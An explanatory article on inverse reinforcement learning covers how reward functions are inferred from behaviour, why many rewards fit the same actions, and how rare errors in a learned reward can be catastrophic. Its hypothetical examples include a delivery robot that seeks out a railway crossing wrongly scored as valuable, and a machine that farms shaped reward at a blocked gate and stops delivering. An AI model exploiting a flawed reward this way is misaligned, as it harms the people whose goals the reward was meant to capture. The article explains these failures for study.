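# Inferring human values from behaviour, and why rare errors in the learned reward can be catastrophic

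## From observed actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how good it is. An AI system can then train on this function as if a programmer had written it, which is useful because programmers often cannot write one by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the robot has only camera images, and that most real tasks, especially those involving people, are far harder to specify. People do such tasks every day, though, and leave records that IRL can learn from.

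AI safety researchers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans write that this would result in artificial agents much more powerful than any human acting on values that nobody has ever observed directly. An observer sees only actions and has to infer the values behind them. The machine then optimizes the inferred reward as hard as it can. A reward that is right in almost every case and badly wrong in a few can therefore still end in disaster, since optimizing it may lead the machine to those few cases.

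### Rewards, policies and returns

A courier delivers parcels to an office building behind a lawn. At the gate, the courier can cut across the grass or follow the path around it. In reinforcement learning, standing at the gate with a parcel is a state, and crossing and walking around are the actions available in that state. A policy is a rule that specifies the action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. "Always walk around" and "cross one time in four" are both policies. The reward function combines everything the courier cares about, including the minutes saved and the grass spared, into a single number.

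Most decisions have consequences that arrive later, and for these the relevant quantity is the return: the total reward collected over time, with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the courier has three deliveries left, crossing pays 2, walking around pays 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the caretaker, on seeing anyone cross, gives that person's remaining deliveries to somebody else. Crossing today then has a return of 2 and nothing after it. Walking around today has a higher one, because the courier can walk around again tomorrow and cross on the last day, for 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. These two figures are the Q-values of the two actions. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return an agent expects from taking action a in state s and then acting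 as well as possible.

An observer can't read a person's reward directly off their actions, because actions depend on rewards through Q-values, which also take into account everything the person expects to happen next. Suppose a courier's reward for crossing a lawn is double the reward for walking around it, but the courier walks around it on each of the first two days. An observer who left after the second day might conclude that the courier likes grass.

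A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected return in such a process.

### The inverse problem and its two uses

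Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns a policy from it. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem of inferring the reward function from behaviour. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), one motive was scientific, because computational models of human and animal behaviour need a reward function and scientists find it hard to specify one. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form. The learner knows the whole decision process except the reward. It also has either an expert's complete policy or a set of recorded trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. From these, the learner must find the reward function that the expert is optimising.

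Economists had already studied this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces a literature from the 1980s that infers people's preferences from sequences of choices, with largely the same mathematics. Control theory has its own version, which dates from Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. Computer scientists added the step of having a machine act on the inferred reward.

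How accurate a learned reward must be depends on its purpose. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two purposes. In imitation learning, the aim is to reproduce an expert's performance of a task, so any reward that achieves this is good enough, whether or not it matches the expert's real intentions. In preference elicitation, the aim is to find out what the person wants, so the reward itself has to be right.

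Most successes of IRL have been in imitation or prediction. Pieter Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), because drivers trade off many things at once and would struggle to write down the weights. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known later project that learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. These results are good evidence that IRL can capture useful regularities in behaviour, but weaker evidence that it learns people's preferences, since a routing system can do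 well on familiar roads with a reward that only resembles what drivers care about.

If the goal is only to copy the expert, behavioural cloning is simpler than IRL. It trains a policy directly on the expert's pairs of states and actions by supervised learning, without inferring a reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares the two methods using an expert who provides example routes through a city. Cloning learns the turns, while IRL searches for the reward that would explain them. The argument for IRL is that a reward should survive a change of circumstances better than a list of turns. If a road on the route closes, the list no longer works, but a preference for short and quiet routes can still be used to choose a good one. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell's version of this argument, that the reward is "the most succinct,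 robust, and transferable definition of the task".

But a reward transfers to new conditions only if it is right for reasons that still hold there. Rawat and Rust report a demonstration in which two methods worked on a simulated four-legged "ant" with its body intact. One, an imitation method, in effect trained the ant on a reward that was tied to the mechanics of its original body, and the ant failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. The other method was built to separate the reward from the mechanics, and the ant used the resulting reward to develop a new, crawling gait.

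Economists have long been interested in learning preferences from behaviour because they want to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars at one of the world's highest rates for decades, with little variation for statisticians to learn from. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. Even if the model fitted past purchases well, that calculation would be unreliable unless the estimated preferences were the real ones. An AI system that has to act on human values in unfamiliar situations faces the same problem, with higher stakes.

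### From a prior to a behavioural model

The inference is clearest in its Bayesian form, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) credits to Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function before any behaviour is observed. Researchers seldom consider all possible reward functions. They often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes saved and metres of grass trodden, and put the prior on the weights. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists uniform, Gaussian and Beta distributions among the usual choices.

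An algorithm can rely on a prior without stating it. Ng and Russell's algorithm contains no probabilities. It chooses the reward function that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. Ramachandran and Amir showed, as Rawat and Rust report, that this is equivalent to picking the most probable reward function under a prior sharply peaked at zero, which assumes that most situations carry no reward. Some such assumption is needed to choose among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

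Inference also requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their actions. Without one, we can't infer anything about a person's values from their walk around a lawn, because they might love grass or habitually choose routes at random. Three models dominate the literature.

The simplest is optimality. The person only ever takes actions with the highest Q-value:

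π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π takes action a in state s. Ng and Russell used this model and proved that a reward is compatible with a given policy if and only if, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much return as any other action. The optimality assumption is brittle because it assigns probability zero to any mistake, such as when a courier who wants to spare the lawn absent-mindedly crosses it once.

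Boltzmann rationality repairs this. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but mistakes occur:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions available in the state. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information. As β grows without limit, the model approaches one in which the person always acts optimally. The formula makes serious mistakes rarer than slight ones, which is at least roughly how people behave. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, also derive the formula from the weaker assumption that the person settles for choices whose reward is on average within a fixed amount of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this, Boltzmann rationality is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

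Boltzmann rationality can be a useful model of real people, though nobody defends it as literally true. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites studies in which this kind of model helped to learn from human demonstrations or to predict human actions. Skalse and Abate cite work that could tell data from human subjects apart from data generated by the standard models. These findings are compatible, since a model can predict people usefully and still differ from them in ways that a statistical test can detect.

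The third model, maximum causal entropy, comes from Brian Ziebart and colleagues. Here the person maximises the return plus a bonus for keeping their choices random:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

E is the expected value, and H is the entropy of the choice at time t, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. It is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The weight α sets how much randomness counts. Gleave and Toyer present the entropy bonus as a device that lets the algorithm treat poor actions as random mistakes, so it need not imply that couriers enjoy being unpredictable. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's own choices. An earlier version of the method counted the randomness of the whole trajectory, including whatever the environment contributed, and so modelled people as drawn to actions with uncertain and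 possibly risky outcomes.

For a single decision that leads to no further choices, maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality give identical probabilities, with β equal to 1/α. They differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose the left-hand gate opens on a single route to the building, the right-hand gate opens on a fork with two routes, and all three routes are worth 1, with β and α equal to 1 and no discounting. Under Boltzmann rationality, the two gates have the same Q-value, so the courier picks each half the time. The left-hand route gets 50% of the traffic and each right-hand route gets 25%. Under maximum causal entropy, the fork adds value because it lets the courier choose randomly between two routes. The courier therefore goes right two-thirds of the time, and each route gets a third of the traffic. Rawat and Rust count this in favour of maximum causal entropy, because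 the Boltzmann model makes routes with fewer forks look more popular than their rewards justify.

Economists derive the same exponential formula by assuming that people choose perfectly but know things the observer doesn't. For example, the observer may not know that the courier crosses on Tuesday because that day's parcel is urgent. The same formula can therefore describe someone who makes mistakes, someone who randomises, or someone who has good reasons that weren't recorded. An observer can't tell which of these the courier is from how well the formula fits the data.

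### The courier and the lawn

Given a prior and a behavioural model, an observer can calculate how probable each reward function is after seeing an action. In the example of the courier at the gate, we now treat each delivery as a separate one-step decision, so Q-values equal rewards. The observer considers two hypotheses. A courier who is indifferent to the lawn gets a reward of 2 for crossing it, because it is quick, and 1 for walking around. A courier who cares about the lawn gets 0 for crossing and 1 for walking around. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1.

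| Hypothesis | Reward for crossing | Reward for walking around | Probability of walking around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2 | 1 | e / (e² + e) ≈ 27% |
| Cares | 0 | 1 | e / (1 + e) ≈ 73% |

The probability of the observed actions under a given reward function is the likelihood of that reward function. Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D)

where D is the data and P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of the reward function once the data are in. For two hypotheses the easiest way to apply the theorem is through odds. One walk around the lawn is 73/27 times as likely from a courier who cares, and that ratio is exactly e, about 2.72. If the observer began with even odds, the odds are now 2.72 to 1, and the probability that the courier cares is 73%. Each further walk multiplies the odds by e again, provided that the choices are independent given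 the reward. Three walks bring the odds to e³, about 20 to 1, and the probability to about 95%.

That 95% depends on all the ingredients of the calculation. An observer who initially thought that only one courier in ten cares about lawns would reach 69% after the same three walks. With β = 2 instead of 1, three walks would give 99.8%, and with β = 0.5 only 82%. The courier did the same thing in every case, so a confident conclusion may depend as much on the observer's choice of β as on the courier's behaviour.

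Researchers prefer models that allow for mistakes because these models can handle mixed behaviour. If the courier walks around on Monday and crosses on Tuesday, the two observations cancel and the Boltzmann observer returns to 50%. An observer who assumes strict optimality rules out indifference on Monday and caring on Tuesday, and has no hypothesis left.

Many researchers skip the posterior and look for the single reward function with the highest likelihood. For example, replace the two hypotheses with a sliding scale on which crossing is worth 2 − c, where c is how much the courier minds treading on the grass, and walking around is still worth 1. Suppose the courier walks around on three days out of four. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of c at which the model predicts walking around 75% of the time, which is 1 + ln 3, or about 2.1. More generally, when rewards are weighted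 sums of features, the maximum-likelihood weights under maximum causal entropy make the model's expected total for each feature equal the total in the data.

If the courier walks around every day, the likelihood keeps rising as c grows, so no finite value of c is best. A prior that gives very large values of c low probability prevents this, which is one practical reason to keep a prior even when the goal is a single estimate.

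### Solving the problem at scale, and acting on the answer

Real problems have too many states and candidate rewards to work through by hand, and the difficult step is computing Q-values from rewards. To compute the likelihood of one candidate reward, an algorithm first has to work out how someone with that reward would plan, which is itself a complete reinforcement learning problem. Bayesian methods usually draw thousands of samples from the posterior, and the original algorithm had to solve the planning problem again for each new candidate.

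Bajgar and colleagues reversed the computation by proposing Q-values and deriving the rewards from them, so their method never has to solve the planning problem inside the loop. Deriving the rewards takes little more than a subtraction, because the reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In the three-delivery example, walking around on the first day had a Q-value of 3.52, and the best return from the second day onwards is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The reward for walking around is therefore 3.52 − 0.9 × 2.8 = 1.

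Maximum-causal-entropy methods search for one reward function, usually by repeating the same steps. The algorithm computes the policy implied by its current guess at the reward, then calculates how often that policy would encounter each feature. It raises a feature's weight if the person encountered that feature more often than the policy would, and lowers the weight if the person encountered it less often. When Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022, only methods in this family had scaled to large problems, and Bayesian IRL had worked only in small ones. Bajgar and colleagues have since extended Bayesian sampling that is exact in principle to continuous states, but the largest systems still produce a single learned reward with no measure of uncertainty.

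The final step is ordinary reinforcement learning, using the learned reward instead of one written by hand. A team that has a full posterior often averages the reward over it first. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) recounts, Ramachandran and Amir showed that a policy optimal for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. After one walk around the lawn, the average reward for crossing is 0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 0, or about 0.54, against 1 for walking around, so a delivery robot trained on the average would walk around. The expected loss is calculated under the posterior, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior and the behavioural model.

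The robot would also walk around every time, whereas under the model even a courier who cares will cross on 27% of days. Because training on the inferred reward removes the courier's lapses, IRL can in principle produce a machine that does better than its teacher, but the machine will also not stay within the range of what its teacher did.

### Comparisons as choices from a set of two

Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of two model outputs is better instead of demonstrating the behaviour themselves. The developers fit a reward function to these judgements and then train the model on the learned reward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning from comparisons as an alternative to classical IRL, which is right as far as the data are concerned.

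The inference is the same, however, and Jeon and colleagues show why. They treat every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, made with Boltzmann rationality. Someone who demonstrates a task is choosing, implicitly, from all the trajectories they could have produced. Someone who compares two outputs is choosing from a set of two, and the general formula shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r(A)) / ( exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)) )

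where r(A) is the total reward of output A. Put the courier's two routes in place of A and B and this is the calculation from the lawn. If an interviewer showed the courier films of the two routes and the courier preferred the walk around, the probability of "cares" would rise from 50% to 73%, just as it did for the real walk. In a language model, an output is a complete answer to a prompt and r is a neural network. Developers adjust the network to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, which is maximum-likelihood estimation again. Only the difference between the two rewards counts: at β = 1 an answer whose reward is higher by 1 should win 73% of the time, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

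The size of the choice set affects how much we can learn from one observation. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If the person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and both end at the goal, their choice shows what they think about the rug but not whether they care about reaching the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug shows both, because the person could have gone anywhere and went to the goal. However, comparisons can cover situations that the person would never get into on their own, and Gleave and Toyer note that well-chosen comparisons can remove ambiguities that demonstrations leave, but require more mental effort from the person.

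The same method also applies to less obvious evidence. A person who switches off a robot has chosen for it to stop rather than continue, and shoes lined up by the door are evidence that somebody cared enough to put them there. Each inference depends on correctly guessing what options the person had. If the courier walked around the lawn because a fence the observer could not see blocked it, the courier had no choice, and the 73% is meaningless.

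### Where error enters

Error enters this process at two points, inference and optimisation. During inference, the data may be too limited to decide between reward functions, or the behavioural model may be misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the person really acts. Human biases make some degree of misspecification inevitable. The learned reward then departs from the true reward, which expresses what the person values. During optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for whatever scores highest under the learned reward, and it cannot distinguish a high score that reflects the person's values from one that reflects an error in the learned reward.

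The usual checks on a learned reward measure its average accuracy, which can be high even when the reward is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that correctly infers the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would lower its accuracy below 99%.

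Comparing reward functions directly is no safer. Arora and Doshi observe that two reward functions can agree on most states and actions, differ on a few, and lead to considerably different behaviour. Comparing policies state by state also fails, because success at the whole task may depend on a single state. Arora and Doshi conclude that one should measure how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward. The loss relative to the best possible policy is called regret. Regret is the right quantity, but computing it requires the true reward, which nobody has outside an experiment.

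Suppose a delivery company tests a learned reward at 10,000 gates, which make up its test distribution, the mix of situations on which it checks the reward. At 9,999 of them the learned reward is exactly right, giving 0 for crossing the lawn and 1 for walking around. Behind the last gate is a railway line instead of a lawn, and the learned reward for crossing it is 2 when the true reward is −1,000. If we take the larger of the two actions' errors at each gate, the average error is about 0.1. A robot sent to gates at random would walk around at nearly all of them, cross the railway on about one delivery in 10,000, and lose about 0.1 of true reward per delivery compared with the best policy. A robot free to choose its own deliveries would go to the railway every day, because the learned reward there is 2 and it can get only 1 at any other gate, and it would lose 1,001 of true reward each time.

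The learned reward and its test score are the same in both cases. Rare catastrophic misspecification occurs when a learned reward is accurate in nearly all situations but badly wrong in a few that matter greatly. Average accuracy limits the damage only while situations occur in the same proportions as in the test. Once a policy can influence which situations it encounters, the main concern is the largest error in any situation it can reach.

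## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even if an observer knows the exact probability of every action a courier takes in every situation, and has the correct behavioural model, many reward functions can still fit the courier's behaviour. The extreme case is a reward function that gives zero to everything. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the courier's. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Ng and Russell acknowledged this problem in 2000, when the field was new.

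If the courier is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can at least rule out the zero reward. A courier with that reward would choose uniformly at random, but this one walks around the lawn 73% of the time. Still, some changes to a reward function don't affect even a Boltzmann-rational courier's behaviour.

### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

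R₂ = c · R₁

If the reward is 2 for crossing the lawn and 1 for walking around, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes these 20 and 10. Every return grows tenfold, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Scaling does affect how often a Boltzmann-rational courier makes mistakes. With β = 1, the courier would cross 73% of the time under the original rewards and 99.995% of the time under the scaled ones. But behaviour depends only on β times the reward, so an observer who doesn't know β can't learn the scale. Rewards of 20 and 10 with β = 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 1 with β = 10.

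Potential shaping adds an amount on entering a state and subtracts it again on leaving:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Suppose taking the path around the lawn requires two steps, from the gate to the path and from the path to the door, while crossing the lawn requires one. The discount rate γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 on the path and 0 everywhere else.

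| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to path | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Path to door | 2 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Gate to door, across the lawn | 1 | 1 |

The path has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−8) = 1.8 under the shaped one. The courier behaves the same way under both, although the shaped reward seems to describe someone who likes setting off down paths and dislikes delivering parcels. Skalse recounts that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that no other addition to a reward function has this guarantee in every environment.

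Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the task never ends. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds exactly 1 to each reward. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, warns that a constant is harmless only when the length of the task is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose a courier receives a reward of −1 per minute until the parcel arrives, with no discounting. A five-minute route then scores −5 and a ten-minute route −10. Adding 2 to each minute's reward changes the scores to 5 and 10, so the longer route becomes the better choice.

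Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average:

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)]

The average is over the next states s′ that action a can lead to. Suppose the caretaker sees a quarter of all crossings. One courier gets a reward of 0 for crossing, whether or not the caretaker sees. Another gets −3 if the caretaker sees and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0. Both have to decide before they know whether the caretaker is looking, so they make the same choices. An outcome that never happens doesn't affect the average, so its reward could be any number.

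Skalse and Abate show that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### What a person's mistakes reveal

A Boltzmann-rational person reveals as much as anyone could need for ranking policies. If we divide the probabilities of two actions and take the logarithm, we get

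ln( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ) = β ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) )

Behaviour depends only on the differences between the Q-values of the actions in a state, just as a comparison between two outputs depends only on the difference between their rewards. Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it leaves these differences, and therefore behaviour, unchanged.

Ten states with four actions each have 40 rewards but only 30 independent action probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This count also leaves ten numbers undetermined, which are the ten shaping potentials, one per state. Skalse and Abate report that Boltzmann behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution when β is known, and that the same holds for maximum causal entropy. A learner with the right model therefore always infers a reward that ranks policies correctly in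 the environment it observed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

Under maximum causal entropy, one reward in this family, r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), perfectly fits any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. For the courier, it gives −0.31 for walking around and −1.31 for crossing. These values only restate how likely the courier is to choose each action, so a reward can fit perfectly and still explain little about why the courier prefers one to the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that even this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same.

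Optimal behaviour reveals less about the reward function than behaviour with occasional mistakes, because it shows only that the chosen option is worth at least as much as each alternative. Suppose a courier can take the path, the lawn or a flower bed, and always takes the path. The path must be worth at least as much as either alternative, but we can't tell whether the courier would rather walk on the lawn or the flower bed. A courier who occasionally made mistakes would reveal this preference by walking on one more often than the other.

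Mistakes are informative only if they happen, though. With β = 1, a person takes an action that is worse by 10 about once in 22,000 decisions, and one that is worse by 21 about once in 1.3 billion. At the gate in front of the railway, walking around is worth 1 and crossing is worth −1,000. In practice, couriers would never cross, even if crossing were worth only −20. The exact probabilities we assumed at the start would differ between the two cases, but no real record of behaviour could show the difference. A learner's estimate of how bad the railway is therefore comes from its prior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even perfect data on behaviour never constrain the reward in situations the person has no chance of reaching.

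### When the environment changes

A machine trained on the shaped reward in the table would deliver parcels just as well as one trained on the original. Suppose that roadworks then block the path, so that anyone who tries to step onto it stays at the gate. The best policy under the original reward is now to cross the lawn, which earns 1. But if the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, as many do, it still gives 9 for trying to step onto the path. The machine can keep collecting 9 at the gate because it never reaches the path, where a penalty would cancel it. Its return under the learned reward is 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, and it never delivers another parcel.

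Rawat and Rust give the general result that reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. Shaping preserves the optimal behaviour in every environment only if the learned reward depends on the actual next state. Even then, the learner has never seen anyone try to step onto the path but remain at the gate, so it could have given that outcome any reward. Redistribution causes a similar problem. If the caretaker starts seeing half of all crossings instead of a quarter, the courier who minds being seen gets −1 on average for crossing, while the other still gets 0.

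Watching people in more than one environment helps narrow down the rewards that fit their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant. They also cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward that fits. In the courier's case, an observer who had also watched during roadworks could have rejected the reward of 9. However, the proof relies on a correct model of behaviour in both environments.

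### When the behavioural model is unknown

The ambiguity is far worse without a known behavioural model. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π can accept any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

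Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function belongs to such a pair. The proof takes one line: for any reward, choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Here are three explanations of a courier who always walks around the lawn:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the best action | 1 for walking around, 0 for crossing | Walk around |
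| Anti-rational | Takes the worst action | −1 for walking around, 0 for crossing | Cross every lawn |
| Habit | Walks around regardless of reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

Watching the courier in other places can't distinguish the rational explanation from the anti-rational one, because a planner that maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. An observer can also keep the habit explanation by extending the habit to include whatever the courier does in each new place.

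Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. If one decision has two options and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that tosses a coin can have an expected regret of 1, and a machine that favours either option can have more. Every reward function fits the courier's behaviour when paired with some planner, so observing the courier can't rule out a reward function that gives the machine this much regret.

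When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Given any pair that fits, a program can generate the person's policy by running the planner on the reward, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The habit explanation takes only a few more lines of code, which store the policy and ignore the reward, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be.

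The anti-rational explanation is also about as simple as the rational one, because they differ by only two minus signs. Occam's razor is a poor basis for choosing between them, since engineers often write costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, and which version is shorter depends on the programming language. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories is right if they always make the same predictions. It does matter for a machine that acts on the inferred reward, because the two explanations lead it to opposite actions.

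Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the behaviour it explains. They point to an experiment on anchoring, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's biases would have to quantify this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

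This is the weakest part of the argument. If human brains produce behaviour by pursuing goals in a biased way, a description of those goals and biases might also be the shortest description of the behaviour, even if it is long. The habit explanation would then be slightly longer. The argument's reasoning would also suggest that simplicity can't identify laws of nature, since one could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. This objection is a good one, but it only helps against the habit explanation, because the anti-rational explanation remains as simple as before.

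### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. No amount of behaviour can supply these assumptions. People evidently share many of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational.

We can reject both the anti-rational explanation and the habit with zero reward if we make the weak assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. Harder cases remain, such as whether someone who keeps buying cake likes cake or lacks self-control. People's judgements of rationality are not stable enough to settle all of these. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

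Another reply is to learn people's biases from data, as Shah and colleagues tried to do in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version in which the learner starts with a planner that is roughly rational but makes random mistakes, and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. The learner can also study the planner on tasks where the reward is known. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, but Skalse reports that Shah and colleagues found significant practical challenges.

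The theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because the approach adds two assumptions: that someone knows what people want in the training tasks, and that people have the same biases in the new ones. The first assumption is sometimes reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants only to win the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer the players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Nobody has a list of tasks with known goals that covers human values in general.

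Economists usually keep the behavioural model and deal with the remaining ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action. For example, they might set the reward for doing nothing, or for giving up on a serialised novel, to 0. This supplies the one number per state that shaping leaves open, and the remaining rewards then follow from the observed probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the method to cases with no obvious anchor. In medicine, for example, a researcher could use records of how patients fared to fix the average reward of standard care.

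A wrong anchor fits the observed behaviour as well as the right one. Suppose an economist sets the value of crossing the lawn to 0 and infers from the courier's behaviour that walking around is worth 1. If crossing is really worth −5, walking around is worth −4, and the courier behaves exactly the same. Now the building installs a parcel locker at the gate, and using it is worth −2. The economist predicts that the courier will mostly ignore the locker, but the courier will mostly use it. An anchor also doesn't help against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the calculation already assumes that people take better actions more often.

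### Returning every reward that fits

A learner can also return every reward function consistent with the evidence, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach. It uses data from several imperfect people and a stated limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible return, rather than an assumed formula for their mistakes. Each person's data rules out some reward functions, and the learner keeps those that remain.

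Data from imperfect people can narrow down the reward more than data from perfect people. Let d be how much more walking around is worth than crossing. A perfect courier who always walks around shows only that d is at least 0. A second courier crosses half the time and so loses d/2 on average. If we know this loss is at most 0.1, d is at most 0.2. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough variety among imperfect people, the set of feasible rewards can shrink to those under which the best policy is optimal or nearly optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to following that policy. They also construct cases in which the feasible-set method's error gets close to zero while maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error on the same data.

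The guarantee holds only if the stated limits are correct. If the second courier actually falls short by 0.3, the true value of d is 0.6, which the set excludes. Even a correct set may contain useless rewards. In this example it includes d = 0, which makes both routes equally good, so Kim and colleagues add further conditions to choose a reward from the set.

Someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) choose between such explanations by simplicity. They allow rewards to change over time and, among those that fit the behaviour, look for the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features. Simplicity works better here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the behavioural model is fixed and anti-rational explanations are already ruled out.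 But it is still a guess about what people want, and it would make someone whose priorities change every hour look steadier than they are.

### Predicting an agent in a new situation

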